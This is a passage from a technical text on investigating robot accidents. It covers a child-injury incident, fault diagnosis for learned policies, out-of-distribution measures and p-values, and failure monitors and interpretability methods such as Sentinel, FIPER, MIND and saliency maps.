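An earlier kick has a clearer explanation, though no published log. In November 2025 a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) records that she lost four teeth and that her family reached a settlement with the museum's operator. According to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a Chinese magazine report, the museum said that the person at the controls had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The museum's statement is better evidence than a bystander's inference, but the person at the controls worked for an outside technology company, so the museum had an interest in blaming them.

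### Diagnosing faults in reinforcement-learned systems

Engineers have automated fault diagnosis for factories, aircraft and software, but have hardly begun to do so for robots that run a learned policy. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, a paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, set out the problem formally. They start with a policy $\pi$, a simulator $\chi$ that produces the next state after each action, and a sequence of observations $Obs$ from the real run. A consistency function gives a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that this policy, acting in a world that behaves like the simulator, produced those observations. A diagnosis problem arises when

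$$\text{consistent}(Obs,\pi,\chi)\le T$$

for some chosen threshold $T$. A diagnosis is then a set of assumptions about which actions failed that fits the observations. In the weak version of the problem, the investigator knows only how each action should work. In the strong version, they also know how each possible fault behaves.

This offers a way to distinguish a mechanical fault from a response to an unfamiliar object. The observations should remain consistent with the policy if the network chose the harmful action and the robot carried it out, but become less consistent if the robot's body did something else. The method assumes that the simulator is accurate, though. If the real floor was oily and the simulated one wasn't, the consistency score would also fall, and an investigator could mistake the effect of the oil for a worn wheel.

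When the policy and the environment are both deterministic and the records are complete, an investigator can find a fault fairly simply by computing the action the policy would choose in each state, simulating its effect, and looking for the first mismatch with the records. Chance makes this harder. In FrozenLake, one of the paper's test environments, a character crosses slippery ice, and in the game's usual form an attempt to go left ends in a move left, up or down with equal probability. If a fault replaces "left" with "up", the character moves up, left or right, again with equal probability. Away from the edges, only a move to the right exposes the fault, so two-thirds of faulty steps look normal. The chance that five faulty steps in a row look normal is $(2/3)^5$, or about 13 per cent. Intermittent faults and gaps in the records make diagnosis harder still.

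Natan and colleagues also released recorded runs for testing diagnosis methods. They cover seven simple environments, including Pong, a simulated taxi and a pole balanced on a cart. In each run, a fault sometimes replaces the policy's chosen action with another. Each environment has ten kinds of fault, except the cart, which has three, and the total works out at 1,000 runs per kind. The paper reports no results for any diagnosis method on these runs, so it doesn't show how accurate such methods are. The benchmark also leaves out broken sensors, delays and tampering, which an accident investigator would have to consider.

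### Sorting failures into categories

Two studies from October 2026 assigned causes to hundreds of failures by robots in simulated kitchens. In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose AI models to control a robot that had to find hidden information, for example by opening drawers or turning mugs over. A program then sorted the failures of three models into missing evidence, wrong decisions, side effects and errors in physical execution.

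For each unmet goal, the program traces the events that led to it, ignores errors that the robot later repaired, and assigns the category of the first rule that fits from a fixed list. For example, if a robot tries to open a drawer and fails, the program records an execution failure, even though the robot also never obtained the evidence inside. For GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model, missing evidence accounted for 43 per cent of failures, wrong decisions for 23, execution for 21 and side effects for 13.

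Some of the logs were not enough to determine why a side effect happened. For example, if a robot tips a mug to read the label underneath and the balls inside spill onto the floor, the model may have failed to foresee the spill, or the robot may have moved clumsily. The program counts an object as observed if at least 150 of its pixels appear in one image with enough brightness. This is good evidence that the object reached the model's inputs, but it does not show that the output depended on the object.

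Liu and colleagues also tested skills separately. GPT-6 Astra opened drawers and cabinets in 50 per cent of isolated tests, but in the full tasks it opened 90 per cent of the target-holding compartments it tried. The researchers suggest that the model had adapted to the controls by then. A poor result in an isolated test is therefore not enough to blame a skill for a failure under other conditions.

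Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, relied on human judgement to explain why their robot failed in 81 of 100 simulated runs. An AI coding agent, run three times on each failure, suggested explanations, and human reviewers checked them against video and the simulator's record of every object's position. The reviewers excluded errors if the robot completed the affected step within its next three attempts or corrected them later. They blamed the earliest remaining error that had prevented success. If the robot never picked up a cup, for example, the cause was the failed grasp, even if the robot later made the movements for putting the cup down. The reviewers attributed 17 failures to planning, 21 to navigation or positioning and 43 to manipulation.

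Three reviewers independently classified 30 of the failures and agreed unanimously on 26. The paper gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of pairs of reviewers who agreed, and $P_e$ is the share expected to agree by chance. If two of the three reviewers agreed in each disputed case, $\bar P$ is 0.911. With 7, 8 and 15 failures in the three categories, $P_e$ is about 0.376. Together these values give the published figure. The reviewers settled the four disputed cases by discussion. On a separate sample with finer categories, they agreed on 24 of 30, with a kappa of 0.79. Most of their disagreements there were between similar errors, such as a bad placement and a failed grasp.

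These rates are high, but reviewers of a real accident would not know the exact position of every object, and they could agree and still be wrong. Neither study has a category for a broken camera, a worn joint or a false answer from a remote assistant, so reviewers applying either scheme to the Austin event would have had to attribute the assistant's mistake to the car.

### Testing the warehouse update

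In the warehouse case, investigators reconstruct the scene and run each software version in it 20 times. The previous version leaves the permitted zone in 15 runs and the new version in 16. To check the reconstruction, they also run both versions in an ordinary scene, and neither leaves the zone.

The old version leaves the zone in three-quarters of the reruns, so the robot would probably have left its zone even without the update. This undercuts the simplest argument for blaming the update. The accident happened two days after the update, but that timing may have been a coincidence.

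A moderate effect is still possible. The new version's rate is 5 percentage points higher, but with so few reruns the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 21 points lower to 30 points higher. Investigators would need roughly 1,100 reruns of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 75 to 80 per cent. The versions could also behave differently despite their similar totals. If both start from the same 20 positions, their outcomes could differ at as few as one position or as many as nine.

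If the engineers restored the old network but kept the new zone software, they have not tested whether the update weakened the protection at the boundary. Reinstalling the old version may also leave the update's changes to the camera settings in place. The investigators should compare speeds and contacts as well as exits, because the robot could leave the zone about as often with the new version but move faster, with less time to stop before hitting somebody.

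Whether the reruns rule out a hardware fault depends on how the investigators ran them. If they used the original robot, a damaged camera could have affected both versions. If they used a simulation with working cameras and motors, the exits show that the robot can leave its zone without a hardware fault, provided that the simulator does not exaggerate the glare. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the foil and the sun, because both were present in all 40 reruns of the incident.

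## Comparing the incident with the training data

Investigators of the warehouse accident can narrow the search for the trigger by checking whether the 12,000 demonstrations covered the foil sheet, the low sun, and both together. They can count the demonstrations that contain a named condition or measure how far the incident's camera images are from the training images.

### Counting named conditions

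To count coverage, people or software label every demonstration by object, lighting, layout, person and task. In the warehouse case, the labels give these counts:

| Condition | Demonstrations out of 12,000 |
|---|---|
| Foil sheet | 0 |
| Low sun | 36 |
| Foil sheet in low sun | 0 |

The last zero follows from the first, because a combination can't be more common than its rarest part. Investigators need a broader label to find out whether training covered glare from shiny objects in general. Suppose 600 demonstrations include a shiny object of some kind, and none of them took place in low sun. If shiny objects were equally common in all lighting, each of the 36 low-sun demonstrations would have a 5 per cent chance of including one. The chance that all 36 lacked one would be $0.95^{36}$, or about 16 per cent. The gap may therefore be due to chance rather than the data collection plan, but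 either way the controller had no examples of glare from shiny objects in low sun.

The count of 36 is also less reliable than it looks. If all 36 demonstrations come from one afternoon, they share a sun angle and probably an aisle and a worker, so they vary much less than demonstrations from 36 separate days would. The count also depends on what "low" means. A cutoff of 10 degrees above the horizon might give 36 demonstrations, and a cutoff of 20 degrees might give 400. An investigator who already suspects the sun will be tempted to choose the stricter cutoff, so investigators should fix the definitions before looking at the incident or publish the counts under several definitions.

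Finer labels make everything look new. With five headings and ten possible values under each, there are 100,000 combinations, and 12,000 demonstrations can cover at most 12 per cent of them. If all combinations were equally likely, the chance that a new moment had a combination missing from training would be

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{12{,}000}\approx 0.89.$$

Real warehouses repeat the same few situations, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a great many moments in which nothing goes wrong also involve an exact combination that never occurred in training.

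### Measuring distance in an embedding

An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an input. Investigators can compare embeddings to look for unfamiliar inputs without deciding in advance what to label.

The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) first scales each embedding to length 1 and then computes

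$$z=\frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert},\qquad r_k(z^*)=\lVert z^*-z_{(k)}\rVert .$$

For an image $x$, $\phi(x)$ is its embedding and $z$ is the scaled embedding. The incident's scaled embedding is $z^*$, and the $k$-th closest scaled embedding in the training data is $z_{(k)}$. The straight-line distance between $z^*$ and $z_{(k)}$ is $r_k$, which always lies between 0 and 2 because of the scaling. A larger $k$ makes the result less sensitive to a single odd training image.

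Consecutive video frames in robot data are nearly identical, so with $k=10$, all ten neighbours might come from the same second of one demonstration. The incident would then look well covered even if only that demonstration resembled it. Investigators can avoid this by keeping only the closest frame from each demonstration, so that $r_{10}$ is the distance to the tenth-closest demonstration. The most similar demonstrations are not necessarily the ones that most influenced the action.

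The Mahalanobis distance compares the incident with the average of the training data and takes account of how much the data normally vary in each direction:

$$D(z^*)=\sqrt{(z^*-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z^*-\mu)} .$$

The vector $\mu$ is the mean of the training embeddings, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of that matrix, and $\mathsf T$ turns a column of numbers into a row. For this measure, $z^*$ need not have length 1. If an embedding has two unrelated numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 from the mean in the first gives a distance of 0.5, while the same shift in the second gives a distance of 5 because the second number rarely varies that much.

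*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced this score for networks that sort images into classes. The score uses one mean per class and assumes that the embeddings in each class follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. They may not, according to the 2022 nearest-neighbour paper. *MahaVar* (2026) describes a refinement by Müller and Hein that first scales the embeddings to length 1 so that they fit the assumption better.

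A robot controller usually has no classes, so the investigator may have only one mean, which can mislead. If half the demonstrations took place in daylight and half under lamps, the mean lies between the two groups, where there may be no demonstrations. An embedding in that empty region would count as the most ordinary by Mahalanobis distance, but not by nearest-neighbour distance. The covariance matrix also takes a lot of data to estimate, because an embedding of 512 numbers has 131,328 separate variances and covariances. When *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) dropped the assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix, detection became much worse on a dataset of 100 classes, which the paper attributes to small samples.

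Both distances can flag an image without showing what in it is unusual. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) computes a nearest-neighbour distance for each region of the image and arranges the results as a map. In the warehouse case, such a map might be brightest on the foil, or on a new poster behind the worker that nobody had thought to label.

### Turning a distance into a p-value

A distance of 0.41 means little until investigators know how large such distances usually are. A conformal p-value supplies the comparison. They compute the same distance for $n$ reference moments that they did not use to build the measure, and then calculate

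$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s^*\}}{n+1},$$

where $s^*$ is the incident's distance, $s_i$ is the distance of reference moment $i$, and $\#$ counts the reference moments at least as unusual as the incident. If 29 of 999 reference moments lie at least 0.41 from the training data, $p=30/1{,}000=0.03$.

The formula assumes exchangeability but no particular distribution of the data. Exchangeability means that if the incident were an ordinary moment, its distance would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all $n+1$ distances. It would then have a 3 per cent chance of being among the top 30 of 1,000. More generally, an ordinary moment has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of receiving a p-value of $\alpha$ or less.

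Exchangeability fails if the reference moments are consecutive frames from the same few trips, so investigators should take one moment, or one summary score, from each trip. The number of trips then limits how small the p-value can get. With ten trips, the p-value cannot fall below 1/11, about 9 per cent, however strange the incident was.

The meaning of the p-value also depends on the reference moments. Comparing the incident with demonstrations held back from the training set tests whether it was unusual for a demonstration. Comparing it with uneventful moments from the working robot tests whether it was further from the training data than the robot's normal working conditions. The second comparison is more useful after an accident, because those conditions may already be far from the training data. Under either comparison, $p$ is not the probability that the incident was ordinary, or that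 its novelty did no harm.

### How the embedding changes the answer

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tests a failure monitor called Sentinel, and its comparisons show how much can depend on the embedding. In one simulated task, two mobile robots close a box with three lids. The researchers trained the controller on 50 demonstrations, then tested it on boxes within the training range and on boxes scaled beyond it.

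For comparison with their own monitor, they calculated the Mahalanobis distance between the robots' current view and the views in 50 successful runs. They added up the distances during a run and raised an alarm if the total passed the 95th percentile for successful runs. To set that threshold, they scored each of the 50 runs against the other 49, because including a run in its own reference data would have made its distances too small. They did this with the controller's own encoder and with two general-purpose image networks, CLIP and ResNet.

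| Embedding | Failures flagged, familiar boxes | Successes flagged, familiar boxes | Successes flagged, new boxes | Mean time to alarm in failed runs, new boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's encoder | 25% | 2% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| CLIP | 100% | 5% | 100% | 8.2 s |
| ResNet | 100% | 5% | 100% | 15.5 s |

All three embeddings flagged every run with a new box as unusual, but their alarms came almost 14 seconds apart in runs of up to 24 seconds. This gap matters if an investigator needs to know whether the input was unfamiliar before the robot's first bad movement or only after it.

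The embeddings also gave different results for failures with familiar boxes. Only 9 per cent of familiar runs failed, so the figure of 25 per cent is based on few cases. The perfect scores of CLIP and ResNet may be partly due to the method, because a running total keeps growing until the run ends, and a failed run can last longer than a successful one.

An accident investigation would naturally start with the controller's own encoder, since the controller computes its motion from that encoder's output. But an encoder can discard differences between scenes. Suppose that in the warehouse case the controller's embedding gives $p=0.4$ and a general-purpose image network gives $p=0.002$. The scene would then be visually unusual, but the controller's embedding of it would resemble those of many ordinary scenes. That would be some evidence against the foil as the trigger, but it wouldn't be conclusive,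 because a small change in an embedding can sometimes produce a large change in the action. Publishing only the 0.002 would be misleading.

### Why something unusual is nearly always present

Suppose investigators check 200 features of the scene, such as the floor's brightness, the number of people and the height of the nearest shelf, and call a feature unusual if its value is among the most extreme 1 per cent. The chance that any one feature is ordinary is 0.99. If the features are independent, the chance that all 200 are ordinary is $0.99^{200}\approx 0.134$, so the chance that at least one is unusual is

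$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87.$$

About 87 per cent of ordinary moments would therefore contain at least one unusual feature. The average moment would contain two, and about a third would contain three or more. An investigator who finds three unusual features in the minute of the accident has not yet shown that the minute was out of the ordinary.

Real features are not independent. Low sun, long shadows and glare tend to occur together, which lowers the 87 per cent. If all 200 features always became unusual at the same moments, the figure would be 1 per cent. The average would still be two unusual features per moment, because the average total is the sum of the features' individual averages, whether or not the features are related.

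One remedy is to use a stricter cutoff for each feature. Dividing 5 per cent by 200 gives a cutoff of 0.00025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent even if the features are related. But a conformal p-value can't get that low with fewer than 3,999 reference moments, and the cutoff is stricter than necessary when the features are strongly related.

A better remedy is to repeat the whole search on uneventful moments from the same robot. Investigators take, say, 999 such moments, check the same 200 features in each, and record the smallest p-value from each moment. If the incident's most unusual feature has $p=0.001$, and 180 of the 999 uneventful moments contain a feature at least that unusual, the p-value for the whole search is 181/1,000, or about 0.18. This procedure accounts for related features automatically, because the same relations exist in the uneventful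 moments.

The comparison works only if investigators treat the incident and the uneventful moments alike. They need to choose the list of features beforehand, because a description as specific as "a worker in a blue jacket holding foil at 4.17 p.m." won't match any other recording. The uneventful moments should come from the same task and place. For the incident, investigators should use the inputs from before the robot stopped moving normally, because its own movements can make all the later inputs look unusual.

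Uneventful trips can also make a suspected trigger less likely. Suppose the warehouse robot had made 1,000 trips down the same aisle before the accident and stayed within its zone every time. The sun was low on 40 of those trips, and a foil sheet was in view on 3 others. If low sun alone made the robot leave its zone on one in ten low-sun trips, the chance of 40 safe trips would be $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5 per cent. Low sun alone is therefore a poor explanation, unless it rarely has this effect.

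The evidence about foil is much weaker. If foil alone made the robot leave its zone half the time, three safe trips would still happen one time in eight. The combination could still be the trigger, since the expected number of earlier trips with it was only 0.12 and its absence from them is unsurprising. Most of the 1,000 trips took place before the software update, and pooling them with the later trips is reasonable only because the old and new versions left the zone about equally often in the reruns.

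### Unfamiliar successes and familiar failures

Even if the incident clearly differed from the training data, that difference may not have caused the harmful action. In the box-closing experiment, the robots succeeded in 41 per cent of runs with boxes outside the training range and failed in 9 per cent of runs with familiar ones. The embedding methods raised an alarm in every successful run with an unfamiliar box.

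Sentinel does better because it also uses the controller's actions. The controller plans 16 steps ahead, carries out 4 and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap by 12 steps. Agia and colleagues sampled 32 possible plans each time, measured how much each set differed from the previous one over the shared steps, and added up the differences during the run, reasoning that a failing controller often switches between incompatible plans. With the new boxes, the best version of this score flagged 99 per cent of failures and only 7 per cent of successes.

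The score works less well when a robot does the wrong thing consistently. In tests dominated by such failures, it caught 44 per cent of them. Sentinel therefore adds a general-purpose AI model that assesses from video whether the task is progressing, and the two together caught 93 per cent. In 20 runs with a real robot pushing a chair under a table, Sentinel flagged all 10 failures and one of the 10 successes.

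Distance from familiar data can be a useful warning sign. Agia and colleagues found that the embedding distance predicted failure quite well when the task was to push a T-shaped block into position. The link between novelty and failure varies from task to task, so an investigator has to establish it for the robot in question.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, measured the link in three simulated tasks:

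| Task | Success, familiar conditions | Success, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting two blocks | 89% | 57% |
| Stacking a block | 60% | 36% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 40% | 29% |

A failure with a new T-shaped block is weak evidence that the new shape caused it, because the controller also failed in 60 per cent of runs with familiar shapes. In the sorting task, a failure under unfamiliar conditions is much stronger evidence that those conditions caused it, because they raised the failure rate from 11 to 43 per cent.

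Their monitor, FIPER, requires two warning signs at once. The first is an unfamiliar input, which FIPER detects with a pair of networks. One has fixed random weights, and the researchers train the other to reproduce its outputs on the controller's embeddings from successful runs. Their outputs match on familiar embeddings but tend to differ on new ones.

The second sign is an uncertain action. At each decision FIPER samples many possible movements, sorts the predicted gripper positions into bins, and calculates the entropy

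$$-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in bin $c$. The entropy is low if the samples gather in a few places, even places far apart, such as the left and right sides of an obstacle. It is high if they scatter. FIPER sums each score over a short recent window, so that long runs do not accumulate high totals merely by being long, and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

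The researchers tested FIPER on the three simulated tasks and on two with real robots. They trained and calibrated it on 50 successful runs of each simulated task and 10 of each real one. On average, it flagged 92 per cent of failed runs and 35 per cent of successful ones. When either sign alone could raise the alarm, with the same kind of threshold, it flagged every failure but also 95 per cent of the successes. FIPER scored 78 per cent, and the best of four earlier methods 69 per cent, when the shares of failures and successes classified correctly were averaged.

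These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose the window lengths and the type of threshold based on performance on the same five tasks. The mathematical limit on false alarms also does not apply to the type of threshold used for the headline result. With a type that it does cover, FIPER flagged 72 per cent of failures and 16 per cent of successes. The 35 per cent of successful runs that triggered both warning signs at once matter most to an investigator, because they show that finding the two together in an incident's recordings does not establish that the novelty caused the harm.

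An investigator who compares only the opening images with the training data can miss the feature that matters. In one of the real-robot tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel, the researchers sometimes twisted the rope about its own axis before the start. The twist changes how the rope bends, but it becomes visible only after the robot has put down one end and the rope springs back.

In these experiments, the unfamiliar conditions changed the physical task as well as the picture. A larger box is harder to close whether or not the controller's training covered it. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) isolated the effect of the image by changing it while keeping the objects, physics, instruction and definition of success the same. They tested OpenVLA, a controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion,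 on five simulated household tasks. They ran each condition 100 times, using the same 100 starting states across conditions.

The robot succeeded in 57 of 100 runs with the clear image and in 17 of 100 with a black rectangle covering part of the image. Since the task was physically identical, the rectangle is a convincing explanation for the difference of 40 runs. It does not explain all 83 failures, because the robot also failed in 43 runs with the clear image. At least $83+43-100=26$ and at most 43 of the failures with the rectangle began from states where the robot had also failed without it.

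A third condition changed the colours and produced no failures in 100 runs. It is hard to believe that distorted colours raised the success rate from 57 to 100 per cent, and Mahato and Ren don't explain the discrepancy. Until somebody does, the result is poor evidence for any conclusion, including that the novel colours were harmless.

They also tested whether OpenVLA's internal activity could be used to predict failure. They trained a simple classifier on activity from one layer of the network to recognise the last steps before a failure. In failed runs with the rectangle, it ranked a step near the failure above an earlier step 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they shifted the image instead, without retraining the classifier, the figure fell to 69 per cent.

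The 97 per cent is less impressive than it seems, because the training and test runs shared their starting states and random seed, so the classifier may have picked up features of those particular runs. On clear images it also gave an average of 3.3 separate warnings per run, even though the researchers had set the threshold on those same runs. This is the many-comparisons problem over time instead of over features, since the classifier has several hundred chances to cross the threshold in a run of several hundred steps. An investigator who finds an internal "warning" just before an accident should count how many the same method finds in an uneventful shift.

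### When the training data are out of reach

Many controllers start as a network that another company trained on a vast collection of images and text. The robot manufacturer then adapts the network with its own demonstrations. Agia notes that it is often unclear how a new situation relates to the conditions in which controllers built on internet-trained models are reliable. If the warehouse controller was built this way, its earlier training may have included foil even though none of the 12,000 demonstrations did, because the internet has plenty of pictures of foil. But those pictures would not have come with robot movements, so the network might represent foil quite well without having seen any example of how to move near someone carrying it.

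Investigators should therefore limit the claim to what they can check, and write "absent from the robot demonstrations" rather than "never seen in training". They can also ask the company that trained the original network to search its training images. The company could report how many images match a description, or the distances to the nearest ones, without sharing the images. Investigators would have to trust the search, but they could test it by including objects they know are common and objects they have invented.

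If the company refuses, investigators can compare the incident with the robot's own successful runs. Römer and colleagues expect FIPER to work for larger pretrained controllers because it does not need the controller's training data, though they tested it only on controllers trained for a single task. The finding would then be that the incident was unlike the robot's successful runs, rather than unlike the training data. This is a weaker claim about training, but it may be more relevant to the accident because it compares the incident with conditions in which the same controller succeeded.

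Investigators could also photograph foil sheets in many positions and check where the controller's embeddings of them are. If they are among the embeddings of ordinary packaging, the controller's encoder barely distinguishes the two. If they are far from every embedding in the successful runs, the controller's internal representation of the scene was unusual, regardless of what was in the original network's hidden training data. Neither result shows whether that data included foil, and investigators may have to leave that question open. They can still identify the trigger, because a removal test requires the controller and the scene but not the training data.

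## Finding what the controller responded to

The 12,000 warehouse demonstrations contain no foil sheet, but that does not prove the foil changed the controller's output. Investigators can look for clues in the network's internal activity during the incident and in the training examples that shaped the action. They need only the preserved network, the recorded inputs and the training data, so they can start before anyone rebuilds the scene.

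### Saliency maps

A saliency map shades each pixel of an image according to how strongly the network's output depends on it. In the simplest kind, the shade is a derivative. If $a(x)$ is one number in the controller's output for image $x$, such as the arm's sideways speed, the value for pixel $p$ is

$$S_p=\left|\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x_p}\right| .$$

A large value means that a slight change in that pixel would noticeably change the speed. A controller outputs many numbers, so the investigator has to choose one before drawing the map. The map for the arm's sideways speed might be brightest on the foil while the map for the gripper is brightest on a box.

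The effect of a slight change can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Suppose the arm's speed equals the amount of glare up to a maximum of 1, $a=\min(g,1)$, and the foil produces glare of $g=3$. Removing the foil would reduce the speed from 1 to 0. But slightly more or less glare wouldn't change the speed, so the derivative is zero, which makes the foil look irrelevant.

Researchers have devised methods that draw sharper maps, but a sharp map can still be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what a network learned should change when those weights are replaced. Plain derivative maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers.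 Some maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network.

Foil has hard, bright edges, so a method that mostly picks out edges would highlight it for any controller. The 2018 tests used image classifiers, but investigators can also scramble a robot controller's weights and make the map again. If the foil is still bright, the map is not evidence about what this controller learned.

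### Splitting internal activity into features

Even a reliable saliency map only identifies a region of the image. To learn what the controller took the foil for, investigators have to examine the numbers inside the network. In a controller such as OpenVLA, each layer holds a list of numbers for every patch of the image, every word of the instruction and every part of the coming action. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network represents more quantities than it has numbers, so one number often helps represent several quantities.

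A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites a list $x$ of $d$ numbers as a combination of a few directions chosen from a larger set of $m$:

$$\alpha_i(x)=\gamma_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{\mathsf T}x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=c+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x)\,u_i .$$

Each direction $u_i$ is a feature, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is how active the feature is. The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which lets a feature be completely off. Training adjusts the weights $w_i$, the offsets $b_i$ and $c$, the positive scales $\gamma_i$ and the directions $u_i$ to minimise

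$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x).$$

The squared gap penalises an inaccurate reconstruction $\hat x$. The sum penalises feature activity, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one thing a person can recognise.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a diagnostic method built on this idea. For OpenVLA, the researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a layer with 4,096 numbers per list. In one group of tasks, about 50 features were on at a time. In scenes with new starting positions, the autoencoder's reconstruction missed 22 per cent of the variation in the layer's activity.

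An autoencoder trained on ordinary runs may have no feature for foil, in which case much of the foil's effect could be in the part it fails to reconstruct. Investigators can check whether the unreconstructed share rises when the foil comes into view.

### Naming and steering the features

Ahmed and colleagues wrote their list of possible names before they examined any feature. Some names describe the present state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator recorded when each name was true. The researchers named a feature only if the name was true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature fired, the feature fired at least 5 per cent of the times the name was true, and the feature fired at least 50 times. When several names qualified, they chose the one for which the feature fired in the largest share of the times the name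 was true.

The name then had to pass again on runs that were not used to choose it, including runs of a new task for OpenVLA. Many features had names that passed. The network's individual neurons, random directions and an autoencoder trained on an OpenVLA with untrained weights produced no names that passed.

An earlier study by Swann and colleagues was less encouraging. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it found that most features in such controllers fired only in a narrow set of scenes, and it classed fewer than one in 200 of OpenVLA's features as general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to method, since the earlier study averaged all the lists in a frame into one and relied on people to name the features. Their stricter test supports them, though the names they gave features cover only actions and conditions they had listed in advance, which did not include glare.

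The 5 per cent rule also makes a feature hard to interpret when it is off. A feature named "bowl grasped" may be off in as many as 95 per cent of the moments when the robot is holding the bowl. If it is on, the robot is probably holding the bowl, but if it is off, an investigator should check the other features with that name before concluding anything.

A feature's name shows only that the feature and an event occur together. To test whether the controller acts through a feature, the researchers held the feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while a simulated robot worked. For 12 of 14 movements in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from 25 per cent or less to at least 92 per cent. Within 20 steps, the arm was 5 to 22 centimetres from where it would otherwise have been. Holding other features or random directions at a comparable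 strength never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points.

In another controller, π0.5, the same test moved the arm the wrong way. A feature named for movement in one direction reliably predicted that movement, but holding the feature cut the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent. Holding random features gave 48 per cent. Classifiers that the researchers trained on labelled movements had the same reversed effect, so the researchers attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes actions. An investigator who relied on the feature's name alone would wrongly identify it as a cause of a harmful movement that it opposed.

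If a feature named "reaching for a package" was unusually active just before the warehouse robot's swing, investigators can set it to its ordinary value in an open-loop replay and see whether the controller still outputs the swing. This is a smaller change than holding the feature far above its normal range, which shows that the feature can move the arm but not whether it triggered this swing.

### Linking the features to a failure

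MIND raises an alarm when the features behave differently from how they do in successful runs. For each named feature, it records whether the feature is on, what fraction of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was on, and how often it has recently switched on or off. It multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned from successful and failed runs, then adds the results. If the total stays above a threshold for three frames, MIND raises the alarm.

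Because the score is a weighted sum, it splits exactly into contributions:

$$s_t-\bar s=\sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j}-\bar z_j).$$

Here $s_t$ is the score at step $t$, $z_{t,j}$ is one of the recorded numbers and $w_j$ is its weight. Bars mark averages over successful runs. MIND adds up the contributions for each name, and a language model turns the largest into a short note. The split explains the alarm's score, which is calculated separately from the robot's actions.

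In one simulated failure, the robot had to put a black bowl on a plate. The alarm came 32 steps after the run started to go wrong. The note listed five commands to close the gripper, and no feature for "bowl grasped" had come on. That is a useful lead, but the closing command accounted for only 30 per cent of the score's rise. The largest share, 32 per cent, came from features that are on in every ordinary frame but were off here, which reveals little about what went wrong.

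The results below include AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random failed run above a random successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how often the note gave the right type of failure.

| Controller and tasks | AUROC, named features | AUROC, all internal activity | Right type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three groups of simulated tasks | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.00 | 15 of 48 |
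| π0.5, simulated | 0.991 | 0.988 | about a third |
| π0.5, real arm, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 | 3 of 8 |
| π0.5, real arm, cups | 0.60 | 0.61 | 4 of 10 |

In simulation, MIND detected failures well but explained them poorly. The language model's descriptions of the recorded features were mostly accurate, but the records lacked the concepts needed to distinguish types of failure. A simple rule applied to the same records classified 16 of the 48 OpenVLA failures correctly, while the language model classified 15.

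Even detecting failures was uncertain on the real arm, where the error ranges for both tasks include the accuracy expected from guessing. With the pot and lid, the best of several variants caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes, but picking the best variant inflates the result. With the cups, the robot failed 14 of 22 attempts. The best variant caught every failure on the second cup but none on the first, because the attempts that failed on the first cup stopped before the arm reached any state the monitor had learned to judge.

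Ahmed and colleagues blame the short recordings. An operator stopped the arm about two seconds after each attempt went wrong, so only 9 to 14 per cent of the frames showed the failure, compared with about 65 per cent in the OpenVLA simulations. A real accident may leave an equally short record. Ahmed and colleagues have not yet steered features on the physical robot, so the evidence that controllers act through these features comes only from simulation.

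### Tracing an action to training examples

Influence functions approach the problem from the training data. They estimate how a network's output would have changed if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Retraining the network without each of 12,000 demonstrations in turn would answer this directly, at an absurd cost. The influence function approximates the answer from the finished network:

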